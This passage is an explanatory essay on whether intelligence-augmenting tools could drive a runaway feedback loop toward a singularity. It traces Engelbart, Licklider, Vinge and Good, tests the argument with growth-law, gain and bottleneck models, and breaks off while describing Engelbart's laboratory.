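# Do technologies that augment human intelligence create a feedback loop toward the singularity, and is there evidence for one?

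## What is being asked, and where the idea came from

Intelligence augmentation means enabling people to work out more by giving them better tools, methods or brains, while they still do part of the reasoning. Writing, the slide rule, the spreadsheet and the search engine are examples. People can also use such aids to design better ones, as when an engineer uses a computer to design a better computer. Some writers argue that this cycle could speed up with each round until it led to a technological singularity, a point at which technology advances so fast that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next.

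The argument makes three increasingly strong claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a tool helps, meaning that people with it do some task faster or better than people without it. The second is that the tool also helps with the research, design and engineering that produce the next generation of tools, which creates a feedback loop. The third is that the loop runs away, meaning that it keeps raising the rate of progress with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or money. A word processor plainly helps people write, and it probably helps slightly with building new tools because engineers write memos, but nobody supposes that word processors alone could set off a runaway loop. Evidence for the first claim is easy to collect and easy to mistake for evidence of the other two.

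### Where augmentation ends and autonomous AI begins

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave an early definition of augmentation in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and find a solution. He included quicker understanding and solutions to problems that had looked insoluble, but excluded isolated clever tricks.

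This definition doesn't require the person to become any cleverer. Engelbart took the phrase "intelligence amplification" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, after first rejecting it, and explained that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained human with language, tools and methods. The brain itself stays the same, though later writers widened the term to include changes to it.

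Autonomous AI is at the far end of the same scale. It takes a goal and reasons its way to a result without people. There is no sharp border between augmentation and autonomy. In slides on Engelbart's report, Nielsen (2015) asked his audience to multiply 427 by 784, which is hard in the head, easy with pencil and paper, and trivial with a calculator. The calculator does all the arithmetic, but the person decides that the numbers need multiplying and knows what the product is for. A search engine takes over something closer to judgment, because it picks and ranks the documents worth reading, though the reader still words the query and decides what to believe. A coding agent, an AI program that writes, runs and repairs software from a written request, can do the planning, coding, testing and debugging. The person may only write a paragraph at the start and approve the result at the end, and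 if that approval becomes a formality, little augmentation remains.

Tools from the calculator to the agent differ in how much of the reasoning people still do. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described much of this range in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), before any of the later tools existed. He placed his own proposal between the "mechanically extended man", for whom the machine is an extra arm or eye, and artificial intelligence. He also described "semi-automatic" systems, which their designers had meant to automate fully. The people in these systems do whatever proved infeasible to automate, and they are there more to help than to be helped. He thought the human share could not always be identified, because in many operations the human and machine contributions would blend too closely for analysis to separate them.

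The share matters to the question of feedback because every turn of an augmentation loop passes through human minds, which think at roughly the speed they always have. A loop made only of machines wouldn't have that constraint, though it might have others.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The best-known meaning of "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that the cause would be the creation of minds with greater-than-human intelligence. Once these minds drove progress, it would speed up, and they would create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. Old models of the world would then stop working.

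Vinge credited the essence of this runaway to the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine" he quotes. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on including machine design among the machine's abilities, which creates the feedback loop. The definition doesn't specify how much each design would improve on the last. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

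The word "singularity" is older than this use of it. Vinge also quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann talking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history as technology accelerated. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, without superhuman intellect. Vinge thought that missed the point because, without superhuman minds, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

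The singularity can also mean a sharp and lasting rise in the rate of economic growth. Glenn Zorpette's introduction to *The Singularity*, IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, presents explosive growth as a consequence of smart machines producing smarter ones in weeks or days. Output statistics could show such a jump in growth whether or not any mind had become superhuman.

The strictest meaning of "singularity" is mathematical. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, objected in the same report that a singularity is properly a state in which some quantity goes to infinity, as the curvature of space-time does at the centre of a black hole. Exponential growth does not meet this definition, because a quantity that grows in proportion to its size doubles at regular intervals but remains finite at every date. To reach infinity in finite time, it must grow faster than that. For example, if x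 grows at a rate equal to its square, so that dx/dt = x², then x = 1/(T − t), where the starting value determines the date T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x grows without limit as t approaches T.

An augmentation loop would lead to a singularity in Vinge's sense if progress kept accelerating under its own power until past experience was no longer a guide. The one change from Vinge's meaning is that the minds driving progress would be people with their tools. The question is whether the evidence shows that this much acceleration is possible. The loop would not have to produce an infinite quantity, and in the physical world it could not, because, as Hawkins objected, growth consumes matter, energy and time, which are all limited. An equation that gives an infinite quantity at a date T is better read as a warning that the model will fail before T. A jump in economic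 growth is not the right test by itself, because growth might rise for unrelated reasons or lag far behind progress in the laboratory.

### From the memex to bootstrapping

The history starts with the problem of storing and retrieving information. During the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush directed the United States Office of Scientific Research and Development, where he coordinated about six thousand scientists. In *As We May Think*, published in the *Atlantic* in July 1945, Bush (1945) wanted scientists to spend peacetime making accumulated knowledge more accessible. He complained that the record of human experience was growing very quickly, while the means of finding a needed item dated from the days of square-rigged ships. The magazine's editor added that inventions had so far extended people's physical powers rather than the powers of their minds.

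Bush's remedy was the memex, an imagined device in which a person would store all their books, records and letters and consult them very quickly. He called it an "enlarged intimate supplement to his memory". Readers have since treated it as a forerunner of hypertext, the linked text of the web. The memex offers only limited support for a feedback loop, because it would ease just one step in research, and finding out how much a researcher's output depends on that step would require studying research itself.

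Licklider wanted computers to take part in thinking, but in 1960 they only solved problems that people had already formulated in full. He gave the example of a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives twenty feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle is over. In the symbiosis he proposed, people and computers would work through a problem together in real time, while it was still taking shape. People would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider had logged his own working hours and believed that this routine work was most of the work.

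Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he described symbiosis between people and computers as an interim stage. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

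Engelbart, who cited both of these papers, made feedback the centre of the plan. He began by observing that people in a modern culture are already heavily augmented. He sorted the means of augmentation into artifacts, language, methodology and training, and argued that a change in one spreads to the others. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies any passage of old text the writer passes it over. Rearranging a draft becomes easy, so the writer tries more drafts and keeps track of more tangled lines of thought. That makes it practical to maintain elaborate working files, which support procedures that nobody would have attempted before.

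Engelbart also tested the effect of a worse tool. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. Their writing became slower and less precise, and they had to write larger when they hurried. He reasoned that a civilisation with only brick-sized pencils would keep different records and attempt fewer long calculations and arguments. The demonstration makes it plausible that the effort of handling symbols shapes what people bother to think about. But it only tested a handicap, and improving on an ordinary tool need not have the opposite effect, since a lighter pencil would hardly improve anyone's mathematics.

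From this, Engelbart inferred a feedback loop in which better handling of symbols helps people form better concepts, and better concepts let them devise more powerful ways of handling symbols, including ways they could not have organised or carried out before. He wrote that most people who considered computers as aids to thought saw only the "one-pass improvement", which he considered barren compared with this "regenerative interaction".

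Engelbart's research plan applied the idea to a group of four to six people, who would build tools for computer programming because their own research required it. They would then use each tool to build the next. In his words, they would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". Once the group had shown that the approach worked, the programme would split. One team would build tools for all the researchers, itself included, and another would turn the results into systems for people with practical problems. He assumed that computer hardware would change little in the first phase and that the gains would come mainly through language and method. He thought this phase "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

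Improvement without end is a weaker claim than acceleration. Engelbart compared the scale of the gains to the progress in personal travel since horseback and sailboat days, which is a large but finite multiple. He had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he asked only for enough formal method to know that an improvement had occurred and to rank rival changes. If a year passed with no obvious gain, he wanted the group to bring in more science. The group could use this standard to tell whether a tool helped, but not to measure how much one round of improvement added to the next, which is the quantity a runaway depends on.

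Engelbart built a laboratory around the plan and kept refining its vocabulary. In *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, a talk given decades later, Engelbart (1999) called the strategy bootstrapping, meaning that new capability is fed back in to "improve the way we improve". The best-known refinement divides an organisation's work into three levels. In the Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ*, A is doing the job, such as building mousetraps; B is improving how the organisation does the job, such as with a new process or tool; and C is improving how it makes improvements, such as with a better method of spotting problems and spreading what worked. Most organisations do all three, but their C work is weak and haphazard. Because C work looks much the same everywhere, organisations can share its cost.

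In Engelbart's scheme, A is an organization's main work, B is the work of improving A, and C is the work of improving B. The Doug Engelbart Institute expects investment in C to turn one-off gains into compounding ones, and supports this with two imaginary companies, of which the one with an active C team pulls ahead. The scheme is useful for describing where feedback could enter, since a faster B speeds up A once, while a faster C speeds up every later B. But an imaginary example cannot show how large the effect is in a real company, or whether it fades after the easy improvements run out.

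### Vinge's case for the augmentation path

Engelbart described a feedback loop without predicting a singularity, while the loop that Good thought would lead to one did not include people. Vinge combined the two ideas at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; interfaces might become so intimate that users counted as superhuman; or biology might improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

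Vinge observed that people who talk about superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project and overlook networks and interfaces because these seem mundane. He called the neglected path Intelligence Amplification, and his first point in its favour was that it was already under way, mostly without its developers recognising it. In his view, every improvement in people's ability to get and share information is, "in some sense", an increase over natural intelligence. He thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

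Vinge's second point was that augmenting people should be a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Building on what people already are ought to be easier than working out what they are and then building machines that match it. As precedent, which he called conjectural, he cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and Lynn Margulis's argument that mutually beneficial partnerships drive evolution.

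He did not want AI research to stop, since he expected each field to borrow from the other. He wanted people to see interface and network research as equally profound, and he listed projects to pursue with that in mind:

- chess tournaments that admit teams of humans and computers, to find out what the pair can do that neither can do alone;
- decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user;
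- office networks that treat a working group as a single combined organism, with something like its own rules of order;
- portable access to computers and networks, away from the desk;
- the internet as one joint tool of people and machines.

Vinge judged that the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought people greatly underestimated its power. He did not predict that it would reach superhuman intelligence before the other routes did. He also considered direct links to the brain. He thought a slow link was feasible and would be valuable to stroke patients, but that adding a fast channel to the existing paths in an adult brain would be much harder, and he suggested starting with animal embryos.

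Much of this case depends on what "in some sense" means. If the measure is a written test, then superhuman intelligence already existed by 1993 in any well-equipped university office, and no runaway followed. The Ph.D. with the workstation is evidence that a tool helps, but the example would be relevant to a runaway only if the pair also designed better workstations, and did so faster each time.

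The argument that augmentation is the easier road has a similar gap. People already have vision, language and common sense, so there is good reason to expect useful results early. Later progress could still be slow, because engineers do not have to build these abilities but also do not know how to improve them, as Vinge's own doubts about fast brain links suggest.

He had hoped that amplification would prove the clearly safer path, since it lets people take part, but he admitted that he could not show this. Amplified individuals, with millions of years of evolved competitiveness behind them, might form "a rather sinister elite". He also named symptoms of the approaching singularity, such as new ideas spreading ever faster.

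Fifteen years later, Vinge wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he expected the singularity to come through some combination of five scenarios: superhuman AI; amplification of human intelligence through computer interfaces; biomedical improvement of the brain; an internet scenario, in which humanity with its networks and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being; and "Digital Gaia", in which the world's embedded microprocessors become effective enough to count as one. He thought a pure internet scenario would leave the most room to argue about whether the singularity had happened.

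Vinge stood by his dates in 2008 and again in a 2010 talk to AI researchers. In his notes for the talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he wrote that the human part of the network is limited to a few billion people, however well connected, while the machines have much more room to grow. He hoped that something like humanity could still guide the process. But if nearly all the growth comes from the machines, people do a smaller share of the reasoning with each turn of the loop, and the augmentation path leads towards Good's machine.

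## The argument premise by premise, and how strong the feedback must be

Vinge gave no figure for how much each round of augmentation must add to the next. To look for one, it helps to divide the argument into five premises, each of which can fail on its own:

1. The tools improve complex reasoning, and not only clerical work.
2. The improvement reaches tool-building, the work of making the next tools.
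3. The new tools improve reasoning again, so the gain repeats.
4. The repeated gain outpaces the rising difficulty of further progress.
5. No bottleneck, meaning a step that the tools don't speed up, holds the cycle back.

A critic can accept that a feedback loop exists and still reject the singularity, because the loop runs away only if the gain outpaces the rising difficulty of further improvement and bottlenecks don't hold it back.

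### Reasoning, and reasoning about tools

People do some of their thinking on paper or a screen, in notes, sums and drafts. The rest happens in the brain, as when someone has an idea or senses that a proof is going wrong. A tool for handling text or symbols doesn't help with this second kind of thinking. A faster editor, for example, helps a mathematician write up a proof but not find it. A sceptic can therefore accept that a tool saves time and still deny that it improves complex reasoning.

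The best defence is to consider the person and the tool together. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) does this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a paper on Good's argument. He lists ways to enhance a brain, including drugs, surgery and implants, and adds that it might be enough to embed the brain in an ever more sophisticated environment, producing an "extended mind" far more capable than the brain alone. A weather forecaster with a computer model fits this description, because together they can solve equations that no unaided person could solve before the weather arrived.

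The sceptic can answer that the forecaster's own judgment is no better than before, but tools also change what the hidden labour works with. An engineer who can simulate twenty bridges in an afternoon can see how nineteen of them fail without anyone paying to build them, and she will probably have different ideas afterwards. So some tools probably improve reasoning to some degree. The size of the effect surely differs between fields, and only comparisons of people with and without the tool can measure it.

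Good's machine could design machines by definition, but a real tool might not help people design better tools. For example, software that finds precedents for lawyers could transform legal argument without making its own next version any easier to write.

Chalmers deals with this by dropping the word "intelligence". He says his argument needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, one in which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. His example is programming ability. He treats it as a separate question whether an explosion in programming ability would also improve science or diplomacy.

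In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes intelligence from skill at design. He points out that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Likewise, if people score higher on a reasoning test while using an augmenting tool, that is weak evidence that they can now build a better tool.

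One reply is Engelbart's plan to start with aids to programming, so that any success directly helps people build tools. A weak form of the premise is easy to satisfy anyway, since almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

A gain can also speed up tool-building through profits. The firm that sells the legal software can spend its profits on more programmers, who will finish the next version sooner. But this speedup comes from adding programmers, and a runaway loop has to accelerate without growth in outside inputs like these.

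### Does the gain repeat?

An optimising compiler can improve itself, but generally only once, which fits Engelbart's phrase "one-pass improvement". A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. When its developers run it on its own code, the compiler becomes faster but still applies the same optimisations, so a second pass generally produces the same program again.

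The gain can repeat only if someone can keep improving the method itself. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. His argument requires an extendible method for the step from human-level AI to more intelligent AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Emulating a brain on a computer has a similar limit, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Writing programs, training learning systems and evolving them artificially all seem extendible to him, because developers have been able to improve almost every program.

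An augmented person only partly meets this test. Developers can keep improving the software, but nobody yet knows how to extend the method that produced the person's brain. Chalmers suspected that any enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose other limits.

An extendible method allows improvement to continue, but the improvements may still shrink. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes their size the central problem. He calls it the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much each round of improvement yields when people use faster computers or better methods of thinking to get more thinking done, then use that thinking to develop still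 faster computers and better methods.

The gain, written k, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes in the next round. Suppose a new tool makes a group of tool-builders 10% better at their work. If k is 0.2, the next round adds 2 percentage points, the one after adds 0.4, and so on. The total is

10% × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = 10% / (1 − k),

which comes to 12.5%. With k at 0.9 the rounds shrink slowly and the total reaches 100%, ten times the original improvement. With k at exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points and the total has no limit, and above 1 each round adds more than the last. (If each gain multiplies the previous level, the k = 0.9 case ends at about 165%, which is larger but still finite.)

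Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in the next round of fission. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod, six inches at a time, out of a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. After each pull the neutron level climbed and then settled at a higher value, because k had moved closer to 1 without passing it. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, which took k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

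Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the pile shows why a rise is poor evidence of a runaway. Anyone watching the instruments just after one of the earlier pulls would have seen the readings rise because of real feedback, even though they were about to level off.

Defenders and critics of Good's argument disagree about whether k stays high. Chalmers imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that yields 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. In this case k is 0.5, and the increases add up to 20%. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks an extra 10% would more likely bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. As support, he observes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer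 and the average person could design nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that Turing's advantage as a designer was small. Both objections seem right, and they leave Chalmers with little evidence that high returns last. Chalmers's fallback is that high returns need only last long enough to reach superintelligence, for example through a hundred generations of steady improvement.

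Thorstad also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This seems to support a low k strongly, though part of the case depends on the units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithms of a player's underlying strength, so a steady climb in Elo is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same chess record can therefore show diminishing returns when measured in Elo and none when measured in odds. For an augmentation loop, the relevant measure is speed or success at building the next tool, which game ratings don't capture.

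Yudkowsky's case for high returns concerns AI, and it counts against augmentation. He argues that farming, science and computers all brought compounding growth even though people could not reinvest the proceeds in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could reinvest in itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. Throughout that history, people have improved their tools while keeping the same brains. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, a feedback loop that works this way should produce growth like that of the past, unless someone also finds a way to change the brain.

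### Rising difficulty

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the ones left are harder to catch. Drug research fits this pattern. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that better researchers would still face this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

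A growth law can weigh this effect against the help that tools give. The version here adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c · (S · A^β)^λ · A^φ

- A is the quality of the tools, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- S is the number of researchers who build tools.
- β (beta) is how far better tools multiply a researcher. At β = 0 they do nothing for tool-building. At β = 1, tools twice as good make each researcher worth two.
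- λ (lambda) is the return to parallel work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they duplicate one another's efforts and get in each other's way.
- φ (phi) is the effect of past progress on the next step. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if they leave harder ones behind.
- c is a constant that sets the scale.

Tool quality, A, appears twice on the right-hand side, once through the help it gives researchers and once through the effect of past progress. Combining the two gives A raised to the power βλ + φ. Suppose S is constant. If βλ + φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the tools improve. If it is exactly 1, the tools improve exponentially. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement, and growth becomes runaway. Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of threshold for AI research.

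The growth law makes Thorstad's objection more precise. A negative φ doesn't stop progress, but it raises the amount of help that tools must give. Suppose that λ is 1, φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. In the long run, tool quality settles at a growth rate of

(λ × growth of S) / (1 − φ − βλ) = 4% / (2 − β).

If tools don't help tool-building at all (β = 0), the steady rate is 2% a year. With β at 0.5, it is about 2.7%. At the threshold, β = 2, the formula would divide by zero and no steady rate exists.

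| β | Effect on each researcher of doubling tool quality | Growth in tool quality if researchers grow 4% a year | Progress if the number of researchers is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2% a year | smaller steps each year |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the output | 2.7% a year | smaller steps each year |
| 1 | 2 times | 4% a year | equal steps each year |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 8% a year | larger steps, but a falling percentage rate |
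| 2 | 4 times | a rate that itself rises 4% a year | exponential |
| 3 | 8 times | runaway | runaway, infinite at a finite date |

The threshold in this example is high, because each doubling of tool quality would have to make every researcher as productive as four. If it only doubled their productivity, a constant workforce would improve the tools by the same amount each year. If researchers also got in each other's way, with λ at 0.5, the threshold would rise to β = 4. A higher φ would lower it. The threshold would be β = 1 if λ were 1 and φ were zero, meaning that past progress neither helps nor hinders new progress.

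These long-run rates also follow from the gain, k. In the growth law, k is βλ / (1 − φ), which is 0.25 when β is 0.5. Researchers would achieve 2% growth without help from tools, and dividing that by 1 − 0.25 gives the 2.7%. Feedback multiplies the growth that comes from adding researchers by 1 / (1 − k), which stays finite until k reaches 1.

So a feedback loop can be real, permanent and valuable without running away. If tools improve by 2.7% a year instead of 2%, they will be about twice as good after a century as they would otherwise have been. Exponential growth alone doesn't show whether there is a loop. In the first row of the table, tools don't help researchers, but they still improve exponentially because the number of researchers grows exponentially. A graph of tool quality would look the same with β = 0.5 and 4% more researchers a year as with β = 0 and 5.3% more, since both give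 2.7% growth.

This weakens an inference that Yudkowsky sets out as one position in the debate, that k must be slightly above 1 because world economic output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Population, education and research spending also grew over those decades. With inputs growing steadily, a k well below 1 would have produced much the same growth.

A period of acceleration isn't proof either. If tools began to help with tool-building, growth could rise from 2% to 2.7% over several years and then stop rising. Growth can also be faster than exponential for a long time and still level off. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model, fitted to a period of accelerating population growth, under which world population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

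Optimists reply to Thorstad that some discoveries make later ones easier. The transistor made many later inventions possible, and in such periods φ may be positive. Thorstad grants that research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort, can hold steady or rise early in a field's life, but he denies that this continues while the field advances by many orders of magnitude. Settling the question for a particular technology requires data on researchers as well as results. A rough estimate near the threshold would settle little, because in the worked case moving β from 1.5 to 1.9 raises long-run growth from 8% to 40% a year.

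### Bottlenecks

Even a tool that brings a huge improvement may touch only part of the work. Suppose that it speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one day, the untouched part still takes 1 − p of a day and the rest now takes p/s. The speed-up of the whole is therefore

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who raised the problem in 1967 for computers with many processors. If a tool makes nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 5.3 times faster. If it makes that part instantaneous, the whole job goes ten times faster. Thorstad uses this limit to argue against the idea of rapid self-improvement in AI. He adds that new hardware depends on mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

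The formula limits augmentation because every job includes a person's hidden labour, which the tools don't speed up. Licklider believed that routine work filled most of his working hours. Suppose it takes four-fifths of a researcher's time and hidden labour takes the rest. Doubling the speed of the routine work makes the researcher 1.67 times as fast. Doubling it again multiplies the researcher's speed by 1.5, and further doublings by 1.33, 1.2 and 1.11. However good the tools become, the researcher never works more than five times as fast as at the start. The help that each new tool gives to tool-building therefore approaches zero, even if the tools keep improving at the same rate.

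This means β in the growth law is not constant. If A measures how many times faster the tools make the steps they are used for, β starts at 0.8 in this example, falls to 0.5 once those steps are four times faster, and to 0.2 once they are sixteen times faster. It can never exceed 1, because speeding up part of a job cannot speed up the whole job by a larger factor. The worked case needed β = 2, so tools that only do existing steps faster could not produce a runaway there. With λ no higher than 1, they could produce one only if φ were positive, meaning that past progress makes the next step easier. Otherwise the tools would also have to improve the ideas themselves.

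The obvious reply is that people notice bottlenecks and work on them. Yudkowsky contrasts a uranium pile, which won't push its absorbing rod back out, with an intelligent agent, which will look for a way around an obstacle. Once calculation is fast, engineers turn to the slowest remaining step, perhaps finding the right paper or running the test, and build a tool for it. In the formula, this raises the share p and therefore the maximum speed-up, which is fivefold when p is 0.8, twentyfold at 0.95 and a hundredfold at 0.99.

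Thorstad answers that a fast and sustained loop requires people to overcome every major bottleneck, since one that remains is enough to slow it. History gives some support to both sides, because engineers have removed many bottlenecks but have tended to find another behind each. How much this matters depends on how high the limit is, since acceleration that stopped at a hundredfold speed-up would still change the world.

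But p can keep rising only if the tools eventually take over the hidden labour as well. The formula sets no ceiling at p = 1, where no steps are left for people to do. As long as people still do part of the reasoning, p stays below 1 and the ceiling stays finite, at least for tools that work by speeding up steps.

### How short can one turn of the loop become?

The growth law treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, people must design, build and distribute a tool before anyone can use it to design another. The length of this cycle is the generation time, which Ord argues has received too little attention. His mathematics covers AI that helps build better AI, including cases in which people still do nearly all the work.

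Fermi's pile shows how much the speed of growth depends on delays in the feedback loop. At a gain of 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, a comfortable pace for the team. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, as fission products broke down. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had produced that gain alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

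Ord's main result concerns growth to infinity by a finite date. He treats the loop as a series of separate turns, each of which adds a finite amount, so a quantity can become infinite by a certdate only if infinitely many turns fit in before then. The time each turn takes, called the generation time, must therefore shrink toward zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the turns take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, and the quantity stays finite at every date. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into a single year. The improvement per turn matters surprisingly little, and may even shrink, provided the total keeps growing without limit.

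Above the threshold, growth is faster than exponential, but however large the improvement per turn, the level can't become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. For example, if each turn adds the square of the current level, the continuous version is the growth law with βλ + φ = 2 and S constant, and the level becomes infinite at a finite date. With turns of fixed length, the same rule gives doubly exponential growth, where the exponent itself grows exponentially, but the level remains finite on every date. Equal proportional improvements with a fixed turn give ordinary exponential growth, and equal additions give a straight line.

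A toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 shows how the time per doubling can shrink toward zero. In the model, machine researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years the speed is infinite. This result depends on the researchers speeding up along with the computers. A person with a faster computer still thinks at the old speed, so work that needs two years of human thinking still takes two years.

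Suppose, generously, that each new tool halves the time people need to design the next one, but that learning and adopting a tool always takes three months. If the first design takes 24 months, the turns last 27, 15, 9 and 6 months, and so on, always more than three. By the end of the fourth year, when Solomonoff's machines reach infinity, the people have completed two turns.

Learning time can fall. For example, a better index behind the same search box helps users on the day it goes live, without any training. But users must still read what they find, judge it, and decide what to build next. Those steps take at least minutes and often months, and designers could reduce that time to zero only by removing the people. As long as people must learn, adopt and use each tool, the generation time has a minimum above zero, so by Ord's theorem the loop cannot grow to infinity in a finite time.

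This rules out the strict mathematical singularity, which few people expect anyway, but not Vinge's. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up in AI research would pack a decade of progress into each year, even with no change in the shape of the curve. A floor of three months per turn would also give little protection, since doubling on each of four turns a year would make tools sixteen times better every year and about a thousand times better in two and a half years. The harder part would be sustaining the doubling, because later discoveries get more difficult and each new tool speeds up a smaller part of the remaining work.

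## Douglas Engelbart's laboratory as a test case

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked why Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute had not achieved runaway growth. Its researchers had built tools for their own work, used them every day and built the next tools with them, which is the loop that the growth law describes. Hanson raised the case at the start of an online debate with Yudkowsky, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). The debate was about whether an AI could improve itself extremely fast, which they called "foom". Hanson began with human teams because he thought that anyone who expected a small AI project to overtake the rest of the world should explain why no small team with self-improving tools had done so.

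### The UberTool thought experiment

People often use one tool to improve another, and a chain of such improvements can lead back to the first tool. A lathe, for example, can cut the screws for a more accurate lathe. When the chain is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set may improve very quickly for a while. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

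UberTool is an imaginary company that has picked a set of tools that seem unusually good at improving one another. It wants millions of dollars from investors to fund repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and focus on making its own tool developers more productive. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

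The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person that he knew of who had come closest to carrying out such a plan. Soon after the computer appeared, Engelbart had understood that computer tools could improve one another in tighter loops than most tools can. He also knew in detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that worked towards them for years. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world.

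The match is also imperfect because Engelbart hoped to pass his system on to other fields, while UberTool would keep its tools to itself. Nor does a runaway loop require one organization to outgrow the world. A loop could run away across a whole industry, with every firm sharing the gains and none pulling ahead. A better test of premises 2 and 3, that the improvement reaches tool-building and that the gain repeats, is whether the people inside the laboratory became faster at building tools.

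### What the group built

In *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart and English (1968) described a laboratory whose researchers were their own experimental subjects. They called the group's assignment "recursive" because the group was to develop tools that would make it better at developing such tools. The researchers aimed to do everything at the computer, including writing plans, programs, reports and scratch notes, and holding much of their conversation.

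By 1968 the group had twelve screens connected to one shared computer, ten of them in researchers' offices. Researchers typed on a keyboard and pointed with a mouse, which the group had invented. They could also enter short commands with the other hand on a five-key handset. The software, NLS ("oN-Line System"), stored text as a numbered outline with links between items. A practised user could display only the top headings of a long document, or the first line of each item, and change the view several times in a few seconds.

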